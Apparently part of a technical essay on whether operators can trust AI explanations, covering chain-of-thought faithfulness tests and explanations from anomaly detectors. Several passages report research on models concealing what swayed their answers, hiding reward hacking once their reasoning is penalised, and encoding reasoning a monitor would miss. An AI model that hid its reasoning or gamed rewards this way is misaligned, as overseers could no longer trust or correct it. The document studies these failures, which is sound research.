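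The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they biased prompts by arranging the answers in a pattern or attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers followed these features, but the models did not mention them in their written reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to write long reasoning traces. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its trace only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

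Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions from two standard benchmarks. In 10,276 cases the answer moved to the wrong option in the hint. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning in each trace depended on the hint. It found that 69.7% of the traces did, with a range from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second classifier searched for keywords such as "professor" and passed only the unmatched traces to a panel of three models. It gave 82.6%. The two disagree much more about some hints than about others:

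| What the hint told the model | Judge model | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

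The large gap for the professor probably arises because a trace can mention a hint without giving it as a reason. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates these cases with the labels "not mentioned", "mentioned" and "influential", and applies the last only if some step uses the hint as a reason. A trace may note that the professor favours C, work through the options, and arrive at C "on the merits". A keyword search counts that as an acknowledgement, but for an operator it may be worse than a trace that never mentions the hint, because it looks like an independent check.

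The two hints with the lowest rates in the judge's column are also the most likely to occur in an operator's tool. An agent that reads old tickets will find its own earlier diagnoses and often a senior engineer's guess. These guesses are often right, but the agent may still not acknowledge using them. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the agent adopts the engineer's guess without saying so, the operator will think two separate investigations reached the same diagnosis.

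These percentages can vary widely between studies of the same model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Chen and colleagues', a difference Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader criterion for acknowledgement. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model can give different answers to the same input, so a single run is weak evidence. Young ran each question once with the hint and once without, so some answers may have moved to the hinted option by chance. In those cases, a trace that leaves out the hint can still be faithful.

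Young also compared the traces with the final answers, this time using only keyword matching. About 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of answer texts. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in what they show the user. A more mundane explanation is that the prompt asked for exactly one option, and a short answer has little room to say how it was reached. Either way, an operator who reads only the final diagnosis will miss most of what the trace discloses.

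### Cutting or altering the trace

A hint test shows whether the trace leaves something out, but not whether the answer depended on what the trace contains. To find that out, researchers change the trace and let the model continue from there. Young describes 2023 experiments on Claude models in which Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased steps. How much the answers depended on the trace varied considerably by task.

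In the SSH case, a tester could delete everything the agent wrote after its first look at the log and then ask for a diagnosis. If the diagnosis is still the backup job, the deleted reasoning was unnecessary for the answer and may be closer to a justification than to an investigation. If the diagnosis changes to an attacker, the deleted text mattered. An unchanged diagnosis is harder to interpret, because the model might have recovered the missing step another way, just as forty identical log entries can each look unimportant when a tester removes them one at a time. The shortened trace may also be text the model would never have written, an objection that applies to the deletion test for attributions too.

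*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests whether reasoning inserted into a model's trace changes its answer and whether the model discloses that reasoning. The inserted text gives a reason to leave an expected name out of the answer. In one example, the reason for avoiding Einstein is that pseudo-scientific groups have taken up his name. In a more extreme version, the reason is hatred of humans. The paper finds that the inserted reasoning changes outputs and that the models don't report it.

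If that holds for operators' tools, the trace of a diagnosis can be more faithful than an explanation written afterwards, because the explanation may omit the sentence in the trace that changed the answer. An operator who wants to know why the agent ignored a log entry would do better to ask for the trace than to ask the agent.

### Predicting the model's next answer

A third kind of test directly measures how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's behavior, which the first two tests do not measure. If an agent's explanation for dismissing an alert is that the address was internal, someone who believes it should expect a different result for an external address. A faithful explanation should make such predictions more accurate.

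*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the procedure in two phases. A predictor first sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and guesses how the model will answer the changed version. It then guesses again after seeing the explanation. The second phase is informative only when compared with the first, because many of the model's answers are easy to guess without the explanation.

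Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the comparison into a score. If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, then

normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

A predictor that improves from 70% to 79% accuracy has a gain of 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3, so the explanation closed 30% of the gap to perfect prediction. A negative gain means the explanation misled the predictor.

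They tested 18 language models on yes-or-no decisions that the models also explained. Most of the decisions concerned short profiles of people, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. The changed version was another profile from the same data that differed in at most two features, so it described a realistic case. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, served as predictors, and no people took part. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains between 11% and 37%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points in accuracy. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read reasoning traces instead of the explanations.

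For 5–15% of the pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. An operator who took such a stated principle as the agent's policy would confidently mispredict how the agent would handle the next alert.

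Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. They infer that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt this, arguing that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without information about that process. Mayne and colleagues' result doesn't clearly refute that argument, since a model's explanation of a heart disease diagnosis might help just by expressing the medical opinions that will also produce its next diagnosis, which takes no introspection.

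Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested for privileged knowledge in another way and found none. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and also trained each to predict the other's behaviour from the same kind of data. The models predicted each other as well as they predicted themselves.

Their cases were also harder. An investigating agent searched ordinary conversations for unexpected behaviour, edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measured how often the behaviour persisted. In one case, a short program contained a function with parameters named "max" and "min", but the code did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b". A model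 that reads scripts and configuration files for an operator could make the same mistake, and its explanation would probably describe the arithmetic without mentioning the names.

Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to write explanations of such behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Three tools that read the model's activations, one of which turns them into sentences, gave no improvement over reading the conversation. The sentences usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

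The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Mayne and colleagues used routine decisions with a handful of visible features, so a model that names the right two or three will help a predictor. Karvonen and colleagues selected surprising behaviour. An operator's daily triage is more like the routine decisions, and a diagnosis that goes badly wrong is more like the surprising behaviour, so written explanations probably help least in predicting the model's behaviour when the operator most needs them.

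It is also unclear how far results from using language models as predictors apply to people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the test to people as well as models, and compares explanations written before the answer with those written after it.

### When training reaches the trace

A trace that is faithful today may not be after the vendor next trains the model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's account of its work on that model, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut here means earning a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

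In a run where a penalty could reach the model's reasoning, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, but the shortcuts did not become rarer. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of solutions associated with shortcuts rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts taken without any mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, since 1.26 × 36.4 is about four times 11.2. Open discussion stayed about the same in a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, so the pressure on the text probably caused the change.

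The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over. But the penalty acted on what the model wrote, so the model could avoid it simply by writing something else. Young cites a related result from Chen and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the outcome. The models learned to exploit hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. A trace can therefore lose its value even when training doesn't penalize it directly.

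Because operators like tidy, confident reasoning, a vendor may train its model on their ratings of its reasoning traces. This would make the traces more plausible and might well make them less faithful, and an operator cannot detect the loss of faithfulness by reading them. Anyone buying the tool would have to ask whether the vendor's training rewarded or penalised the text of the traces, and repeat the hint test after each update.

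### Does unfaithful mean useless?

An incomplete trace can still be useful evidence, so these results don't imply that operators should ignore what models write about themselves.

Suppose that a colleague's note sways one in five of an agent's diagnoses. Suppose also that the trace acknowledges this in 70% of those cases, which is about Young's overall rate, and never does so falsely. If the operator sees no acknowledgement, the probability that the note swayed the diagnosis is

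(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 0.07,

down from 0.2. At the 25% that Chen and colleagues measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it is still 0.16. An acknowledgement is informative in both cases, while silence is fairly reassuring in the first and almost worthless in the second. So the value of a trace depends on a rate that varies with the model and the type of hint, and a multiple-choice benchmark can't supply that rate for a particular company's tickets.

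A stronger defence of traces applies to tasks that a model cannot do without writing. A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each token. To match 200 login attempts against a backup schedule, it needs somewhere to keep intermediate results, and the trace is the obvious place. Part of the work must then be in the text. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, so hint tests may make traces look less informative than they are in long investigations. Young attributes a similar position to Baker and colleagues, who hold that a trace can be highly informative for monitoring even if it doesn't mirror the model's internal computation.

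I find no reason to dispute this as far as it goes, but it covers less than an operator would like.

Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to complete a task, something else may determine its decision. An agent might need to write out all 200 comparisons, find that both a backup job and an intruder fit them, and then choose the backup job because of the note in the ticket. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* makes the general objection, and its hints include remarks as slight as a user saying that they keep coming back to option C. The written reasoning may also be hard to read. Young cites Roger and Greenblatt's finding that models can encode reasoning in a trace in ways a human reader would not notice.

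An agent does much of the work a task requires through tools. For example, it can't know what a backup configuration contains without opening the file, and the software will log that step whether or not the agent's reasoning trace mentions it. The argument that a trace is reliable when the task requires the steps in it therefore supports relying on the log at least as strongly as it supports relying on the trace.

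The other reply is that a checkable argument has value whatever produced it. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that the model set out the evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis and leave the decision to a person. This works for claims an operator can check, such as the deleted account, but the existence of a good argument is not evidence that a diagnosis is right. DeepSeek V3 justified wrong answers as readily as right ones, and its justifications made readers more likely to accept both. If a model will argue well for any diagnosis, the operator learns only from the claims that could have failed a check but passed.

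Checking host01 cannot settle some questions about the model, such as whether the agent would have blamed the backup job without the colleague's note. The operator's organisation can test this without relying on the agent's explanation, by deleting the note and repeating the diagnosis several times. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation at about $1–2, and at less than a tenth of that with a cheaper investigating model. For a centre with 3,832 alerts a day, investigating every alert at $1–2 each would cost between $3,800 and $7,700 daily, which is hard to justify, but $1–2 is trivial for a diagnosis that would shut down a production system. The organisation needs to have saved the logs and tool results as the agent first saw them, because a live system will have changed by the time of the test.

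## How a detected anomaly is explained

An alert usually passes through several programs before an operator reads an explanation of it, and each program can add a mistake. The simplest tools present the generative model's error on each part of the input as the explanation. Other tools pass those errors, or attributions calculated from them, to a language model that writes a paragraph. In some tools, a single language model both flags and explains the anomaly.

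### Reconstruction error as an explanation

Suppose a cooling pump has three sensors, for motor current, outlet pressure and water temperature. Engineers express each reading as a number of standard deviations above or below its usual average, and an autoencoder trained on normal operation rebuilds each new set of readings x as x̂. Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, give the anomaly score as the sum of the squared differences:

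L = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Now the pressure gauge fails and reads far too high, while the pump itself works normally.

| Sensor | Reading | Rebuilt value | Squared error | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor current | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 31% |
| Outlet pressure | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.44 | 69% |
| Water temperature | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | under 1% |

The score is 2.09. If that exceeds the threshold, the operator gets an alert and a chart with a long bar for pressure and a shorter one for motor current. The errors shown by the bars add up exactly to the score, so the chart is faithful to the detector. But 31% of the score comes from the motor current sensor, which has nothing wrong with it.

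Explaining an anomaly by the error on each sensor can misdirect a repair. *Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems* (2022) describes a workflow in which the total error raises the alert, the error on each sensor identifies the affected signals, and a look-up table matches those signals to a part of the plant. If motor current is one of those signals, such a table might send an engineer to the motor even if the fault is elsewhere.

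### Why the error spreads

An autoencoder relies on relationships between the sensors to compress its input. When this pump runs faster, its current and pressure rise together, so one internal number can represent both. The false pressure reading raises that number, which also raises the rebuilt current. The two healthy sensors' readings limit this increase, so the rebuilt pressure stays below 3.0.

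The largest error can even fall on a healthy sensor. Consider a simpler autoencoder that keeps only one number,

c = 0.48 × current + 0.80 × pressure + 0.36 × temperature,

and rebuilds the three readings as 0.48c, 0.80c and 0.36c. If the gauge reads 2.5 while the other two sensors read 0, c is 2 and the rebuilt values are 0.96, 1.60 and 0.72. The squared errors are 0.92 for current, 0.81 for pressure and 0.52 for temperature. An operator who starts with the longest bar will inspect the motor.

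Engineers call this smearing. According to *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019), it affects every method that locates faulty sensors by such errors. One remedy is to calculate how far the score would fall if a single reading were replaced with the best possible value. In the example, changing the pressure reading to 0 would lower the score from 2.25 to 0, while the best replacement for the reading for current would lower it only to 1.05. *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) reports that for linear models like this one, when only one sensor is faulty, no healthy sensor can score higher than the faulty one by this measure. The ordinary errors do not guarantee this.

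Dahiya and Gupta (2026), in *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles*, give an idea of how much this matters in practice. They added artificial faults to measurements from a 12-litre diesel engine and compared ways of finding the faulty sensor. Among the faults that raised an alarm, the sensor with the largest autoencoder error was the right one in 85.7% of cases, while a method that tests replacement values was right in 96.7%. This comparison is probably unfair to autoencoders, because 19 of the 21 autoencoder training runs stopped before they converged. A third method, which predicted each sensor from the others and chose the largest error after adjusting for each prediction's uncertainty, was right in 97.4% of cases. This suggests that smearing need not do much harm if the errors come from a suitable model.

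Choosing a different detector can improve the explanation, but sometimes makes detection worse. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (Elrashid, Deschênes et al., 2026) compared a standard autoencoder for sound recordings with a masked one, which learns to fill in hidden parts of its input. The masked version gave more faithful explanations but detected anomalies slightly less well. A buyer who compares products only by detection rate would choose the standard version and get less faithful explanations.

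### Other ways to read the same error

Some features are hard to reconstruct even in normal traffic, so a large error on them means little. In *Towards Understanding Alerts raised by Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues (2024) therefore rank each feature of a network connection by how unusual its error is compared with its errors on normal traffic. They tested this by inserting noise into one known feature and recording where each method ranked it. The average rank was 1.39 with their method, 1.49 with the raw errors, 2.15 with SHAP (an attribution method based on Shapley values) and 7.8 with a random order.

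SHAP also took 28 seconds per alert, compared with about two thousandths of a second for Lanvin and colleagues' method. At that speed, explaining a day's 3,832 alerts would take SHAP almost 30 hours. The gap in accuracy is less clear. Many network features carry the same information (a web server that returns status code 200 also returns the message "OK"), so a method may pick a feature equivalent to the altered one and still be right. When Lanvin and colleagues allowed for this, SHAP's average rank improved to 1.26. But the test had also become much easier, since even a random order improved to 1.85.

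Antwarg and colleagues instead select the features with the largest errors, then use SHAP to calculate which other features led the autoencoder to rebuild those values wrongly. In the one-number pump example, this method would attribute the whole rebuilt current of 0.96 to the pressure reading, which would lead the operator to the broken gauge. Their example is a prescription for a large amount of painkillers, written for a 30-year-old man with no other illnesses who was recently in a car accident. The display shows which features pushed the rebuilt amount away from the true amount and which pushed it closer. The accident might well be in the second group, which would give the reader a reason to think the prescription was legitimate.

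An explanation can also describe the smallest change that would have prevented the alert. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) adds a step that selects which signals may change. For an unbalanced rotor, its explanation changed only two signals, while those from the comparison methods changed all of them. The method produced valid explanations for 1,338 of 1,350 anomalies in industrial data. An operator can inspect two signals fairly quickly, but the explanation shows only a change that would have prevented the alert, and several other changes might have done the same.

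### Surprising words in a log

For a language model trained on normal logs, the counterpart of the reconstruction error is the improbability of each token. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, uses the average

s(x) = (1/T) Σₜ −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where T is the number of tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Otsu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heavy Log Curation*, use the exponential of this average, called perplexity, and also let the model take recent log entries into account. They assume that attacks change the vocabulary, the syntax or the order of events in a log, so that a model of normal logs will find them improbable. *Good Enough to Learn* (2025), on logs from vehicle control units, flags individual tokens. A token counts as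 anomalous if its perplexity exceeds a threshold or, by another measure, if it isn't among the k tokens the model ranked as most likely.

The surprise of each token then serves as an explanation, but random values also have high surprise. In the SSH entry from host01, the connecting computer picked the port number almost at random. If it chose among the 16,384 ports set aside for temporary connections, even a perfect model could give the actual port a probability of only 1/16,384, which adds 9.7 to the sum. The name "admin" would add 4.6 at a probability of 0.01. A display that coloured each field according to its surprise would therefore highlight the port most strongly, even in harmless logins. Comparing each field's surprise with its usual level, as Lanvin and colleagues do with reconstruction errors, should remove most of this effect.

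A more troubling version of the problem appears in detectors that look for employees who misuse their access, where Angdembay found that the score depended partly on who the worker was. In the simulated data, each day of a worker's activity became a text that began with a profile, including organisational and personality fields, and continued with what the worker did. The chance that a day with misuse scored higher than a normal day was 0.663 with all tokens, 0.843 with only the behaviour tokens and 0.464 with only the profile, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Including the profile therefore made detection worse. An analyst who asks why the detector flagged a particular day may get an explanation based on the worker's profile instead of what the worker did that day.

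Surprise also shows only which tokens the model failed to predict, not what in the model or the earlier text led to the failure. Angdembay looked for the cause in the model's internal features and chose five that were especially active on days with misuse. Removing them made the model worse at predicting behaviour, but no more so on days with misuse than on matched normal days. The model used the features, but there was no sign that they were specifically connected to misuse. Results of this kind also depend heavily on the control, a similar edit that leaves the features in place. In 33 of 34 runs, a small change in how the test defined "similar" removed at least 58% of the measured effect or reversed it.

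Otsu and colleagues smooth the scores over time, because attacks tend to produce suspicious entries in bursts. Smoothing improves detection, but it can push an ordinary entry's score over the threshold because the entries around it scored high. No word in that entry will then explain the alert.

A detector can also succeed for the wrong reason. The released training and test files of AIRTAG, an earlier log detector, still contained the correct answers, marked by a plus sign at the end of each malicious line. AIRTAG's word-frequency filter for removing false alarms stopped working properly once Otsu and colleagues removed the signs. A faithful explanation of AIRTAG's decisions might have exposed the mistake by pointing to the plus sign. A language model asked to explain the same alerts would more likely have described the attack.

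### Turning the attribution into prose

*Toward Human-Centered Explainability* (Padín Torrente, Carneiro and Ortega-Fernández, 2026) combines an autoencoder, SHAP and a language model to explain alerts from a company network. The autoencoder raises the alert, SHAP scores how much each traffic feature contributed to it, and the language model writes an explanation for the security analyst. The language model runs locally, so the company doesn't have to send its network data to an outside provider. Human experts validate the background knowledge in the prompt, which should reduce guessing about what a feature means.

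Another language model graded the explanations against a rubric. Smaller models improved significantly as they received more of the validated context, and came closer to larger models while using much less computing power. This matters to security teams with modest hardware. But the evaluation covered only attacks from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public network traffic dataset, so it doesn't show what the pipeline would write about false alarms, which make up most of the alerts that SOC analysts read.

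The grades also can't show that the attributions were right. *HiFi-XAI* proposes an alternative to SHAP that accounts for relationships between network features. Across five detectors, removing the features this method ranked highest had more effect than removing SHAP's top-ranked features.

A language model can misstate an attribution even when the attribution itself is sound. *ExAI5G* (2026) tested four language models on 20 alerts from an intrusion detector for 5G networks. All four produced output with the right structure, and two earned average scores of 4.6 and 4.5 for how actionable their explanations were. But one model sometimes confused the signs of the attributions, which show whether a feature raised or lowered the detector's score. This error can present evidence that traffic is harmless as evidence of an attack. Twenty alerts are too few to estimate how often this would happen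 in use.

### When one model flags and explains

A language model can also judge a log entry directly, and a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can judge a photograph of a machine part. No attribution has to pass between programs, so none can be lost in transfer. However, the judgement relies largely on what the model learned in training, and what counts as normal differs between systems.

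*Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion* (2025) reports that smaller language models relying only on their internal knowledge labelled nearly every event as anomalous, and that larger ones such as Mistral-7B still misclassified many normal entries. The best results came from adding information about both the log collection as a whole and the particular entry. A false alarm from a model without this information may be especially hard to recognise, because the error that caused the alarm probably also shapes the explanation, so the operator reads a coherent account of a fault that doesn't exist.

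AnomalyExplainerBot, the log chatbot of Balasubramanian and colleagues, combines a RoBERTa classifier with GPT-4o, though it looks like a single model to its users. They upload a file and get back a description of the event, its severity, possible causes and recommended actions. The classifier, which raises the alert, only labels each entry as normal or anomalous, so the severity, causes and actions must come from GPT-4o.

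On 500 test samples, RoBERTa had an accuracy of 99.6% but found only 91% of the anomalies. The published figures imply that there were about 23 anomalies and that it missed two. Falcon-7B, another model in the comparison, reached 95.4% accuracy by labelling every sample normal, so accuracy is a poor measure when anomalies are this rare. When RoBERTa misses an anomaly, GPT-4o can't correct the error, and the user receives an ordinary message that there is nothing to report.

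Of the 13 participants, seven said they somewhat trusted the bot's detections, one reported low trust, and one or two reported full trust (the published counts differ). Nobody used a version without explanations, so these answers can't show whether the explanations raised trust. The questionnaire measured trust in general, not whether participants believed the correct detections more than the false ones, which premise 3 requires.

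### One wrong explanation from start to finish

In the example of the pump with the broken pressure gauge, the operator can carry out the wrong repair even if no single program makes a serious mistake.

The autoencoder correctly raises an alert, because the three readings don't normally occur together. But its score doesn't show whether the gauge or the pump is broken. Dahiya and Gupta make the same point about their engine, where a physical change or a model error can trigger an alarm even when every sensor works.

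The attribution assigns 69% of the score to pressure and 31% to motor current. It is faithful because these are the actual terms of the score, but it shows the operator two symptoms when there is only one.

The language model receives as input that pressure is above its rebuilt value and motor current is below its own, and it writes that the pump shows "high pressure and low motor current". But the current, at 0.1, is almost exactly at its usual average. It is low only relative to the rebuilt value of 0.9, which the false pressure reading produced.

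The model then uses general knowledge to complete the explanation. In a centrifugal pump, high outlet pressure and low motor current are typical of a blocked outlet, because a pump that moves little water needs less power. The model's output suggests that somebody has closed a valve downstream and recommends stopping the pump to inspect the valve. An experienced operator would recognise that the statement about centrifugal pumps is true, and might trust the diagnosis more as a result. But the valve is open, and if the operator follows the advice, the plant loses its cooling during the inspection.

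Restricting the tool to a fixed list of faults might not prevent this. Dahiya and Gupta tested their system on three kinds of fault outside the five it had learned, such as a reading stuck at one value. It reported one of the five familiar faults in 90% to 98.5% of cases, although it could have withheld a diagnosis.

The attribution would pass a faithfulness test. Checking the raw reading would show that the claim about low motor current is wrong, if the tool displays that reading. Replacing each reading in turn would probably identify the gauge as the problem, as would comparing it with a second gauge on the same pipe.

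## How explanations of anomalies are evaluated

An explanation of an anomaly has several separate properties, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others. The explanation of the cooling pump's alert was clear, confident and easy to act on, so the operator would probably have rated it highly for clarity, but the plant would have lost its cooling if the operator had followed it.

### Six properties

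| Property | What it requires | The pump explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Location | It points to the part or the period where the fault is | Partly: the pressure signal is right, the motor current is not |
| Cause | It gives the true cause of the fault | No: the gauge is broken and the valve is open |
| Faithfulness | It reports what determined the detector's output | Yes, for the two signals behind the score |
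| Groundedness | The evidence supports its claims | No: the motor current is at its usual level |
| Clarity | The operator can follow it | Yes |
| Actionability | The operator can do something with it | Yes: stop the pump and inspect the valve |

Premise 1 requires faithfulness, and premise 2 requires location, cause, groundedness and clarity. Actionability matters mostly for premise 4. An explanation that is wrong about the cause does more harm if it is also clear and actionable.

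An explanation can locate an anomaly without identifying it. In *Detecting Time Series Anomalies Like an Expert*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with SAGE, a system of language-model agents that examine a series of measurements with statistical tools and write a report. They inserted nine types of anomaly into 156 artificial series. When the shape of a recurring pattern had changed, the agent responsible for patterns found the right stretch of data in 97% of cases, but the system named the right type in only 31% of those. Even a correct type, such as "level shift", only describes how the measurements changed. Kang and colleagues point out that the outside event that caused the shift can't be determined from a single series.

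An explanation can also reach the right cause by invalid reasoning. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave language models the alerts from cloud applications with a known fault, along with access to a map of how the components connect. The models had to propose three causes and the path by which the fault had spread from each. On one dataset, Qwen 3 4B, a small open model working as an agent, included the right component in its three proposals in 43% of cases, compared with 30% for random guessing. But it gave a path that exists on the map in only 2% of cases. The model had explored the map in fewer than a quarter of its runs, so it must have guessed most of the paths.

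Suppose such a model correctly identifies a payment database as the source of a fault, but its explanation has the fault reaching the website through a login service that has no connection to the database. An engineer who restarts the database without checking the explanation will fix the fault, but a more careful engineer who checks the login service first and finds nothing wrong with it may reject the correct diagnosis.

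On the harder dataset, the reverse happened with Llama 3.3, a larger open model, which gave a valid path in 73% of cases but the right component in 14%. A path counts as valid here if its connections exist, even if the fault did not travel along them, so an automatic check of the path would pass many wrong diagnoses. Both models are well behind today's best, and the rates for current models are probably quite different.

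### Three levels of evaluation

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels of evaluation, which it credits to a 2017 paper by Doshi-Velez and Kim. Functionally grounded evaluation uses automatic measures, such as the deletion test for attributions, and involves no people. Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often lay people, a simplified task. Application-grounded evaluation has practitioners do their real task with and without the explanation.

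The levels of evaluation suit different properties. Only an automatic test can establish faithfulness, because a reader can't see what determined a score. Automatic measures can also check whether an explanation gives the right location and cause if the answer is known, usually because researchers planted the fault themselves. Readers have to judge clarity, and finding out whether an explanation leads to better decisions requires observing those decisions.

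Small simplifications in a study's design can change its result, even when the participants are professionals. Jesus and colleagues found that explanations made analysts more accurate at detecting fraud in online shopping. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the study with the same three professional fraud analysts. A random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, scored each transaction, and three attribution methods explained the score. In the earlier study, half the transactions were fraudulent, the analysts could only accept or reject them, and every error counted equally. In the new one, 15% were fraudulent, as in the company's real review queue, and the analysts could pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague. Its main measure was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

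Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that the explanations helped. The analysts lost 8.9% of possible revenue when they saw only the score, and between 9.7% and 11.6% when they also saw a genuine explanation. Genuine explanations also raised the time per transaction from 51 seconds to between 58 and 67. With placebo explanations, the analysts lost 9.0% when the listed features were random and 9.7% when they were irrelevant, such as the last two digits of an internet address. The study had only three analysts, so these differences may well be due to chance.

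The ranking of the conditions also depended on the measure. LIME, one of the three attribution methods, had the highest accuracy of all the conditions, at 83.2%, but also the greatest loss of revenue. This can happen when an analyst is right about many cheap transactions and wrong about a few expensive ones. The same is presumably true of alerts, where one missed intrusion may be worse than a hundred needless checks.

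### What ratings can show

Ratings are much easier to collect than real decisions. *LogSemFuse* (Jabri, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used ratings to evaluate an add-on for existing log anomaly detectors. The add-on compares each session, a group of related log entries, with event patterns and rules learned from past anomalies, and asks the language model GPT-4o-mini whether the session looks risky. A fixed rule combines these signals with the original detector's output. The explanation gives the patterns and rules that matched and the language model's reasoning.

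Nine doctoral students, two postdoctoral researchers and three professional developers compared LogSemFuse's explanations with ones that GPT-4o-mini wrote directly for the same ten sessions, without knowing which was which. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated LogSemFuse 4.35 for clarity and GPT-4o-mini 3.07, the largest gap among the five criteria. The scores were 4.06 and 3.17 for technical soundness, and 4.13 and 3.06 for overall quality.

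All ten sessions really were anomalous, so nobody read an explanation of a false alarm. A system that wrote an equally convincing account of every alert, true or false, could have earned the same ratings. This is a serious gap for security analysts, since most of the alerts they read are false.

The scores for technical soundness are also hard to interpret, because the data record only whether a session was anomalous, not why. In one published example, a distributed file system marked a block of data as invalid, deleted it, and then received a redundant request to store it. GPT-4o-mini's explanation was that such requests may indicate problems with block management. LogSemFuse's explanation was that the replication pipeline, which copies blocks between machines, had broken down. The second explanation is more specific and reads like an expert's, but the participants had no record of the true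 cause to check it against.

They also could not judge faithfulness. When Jabri and colleagues removed the language model's signal, detection did not measurably change on one of their three datasets and barely changed on another. On those two datasets, the paragraph of reasoning, which is probably what readers notice first, came from a component that had little effect on the decisions. Jabri and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't fully capture how useful the explanations are for triage.

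Kang and colleagues asked ten evaluators with technical experience to rate reports by SAGE and three other language-model systems on 25 samples, again without knowing which system had produced which report. SAGE averaged 4.18 out of 5 overall, and the next best system, LLMAD, averaged 3.47. The evaluators scored accuracy, validity, clarity and usefulness separately, and these scores sometimes differed sharply. One evaluator gave LLMAD an average of 4.00 for accuracy but only 1.88 for usefulness.

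The evaluators also saw where the true anomalies were, so they could judge accuracy better than the participants in the LogSemFuse study. Operators, however, have to decide without this information.

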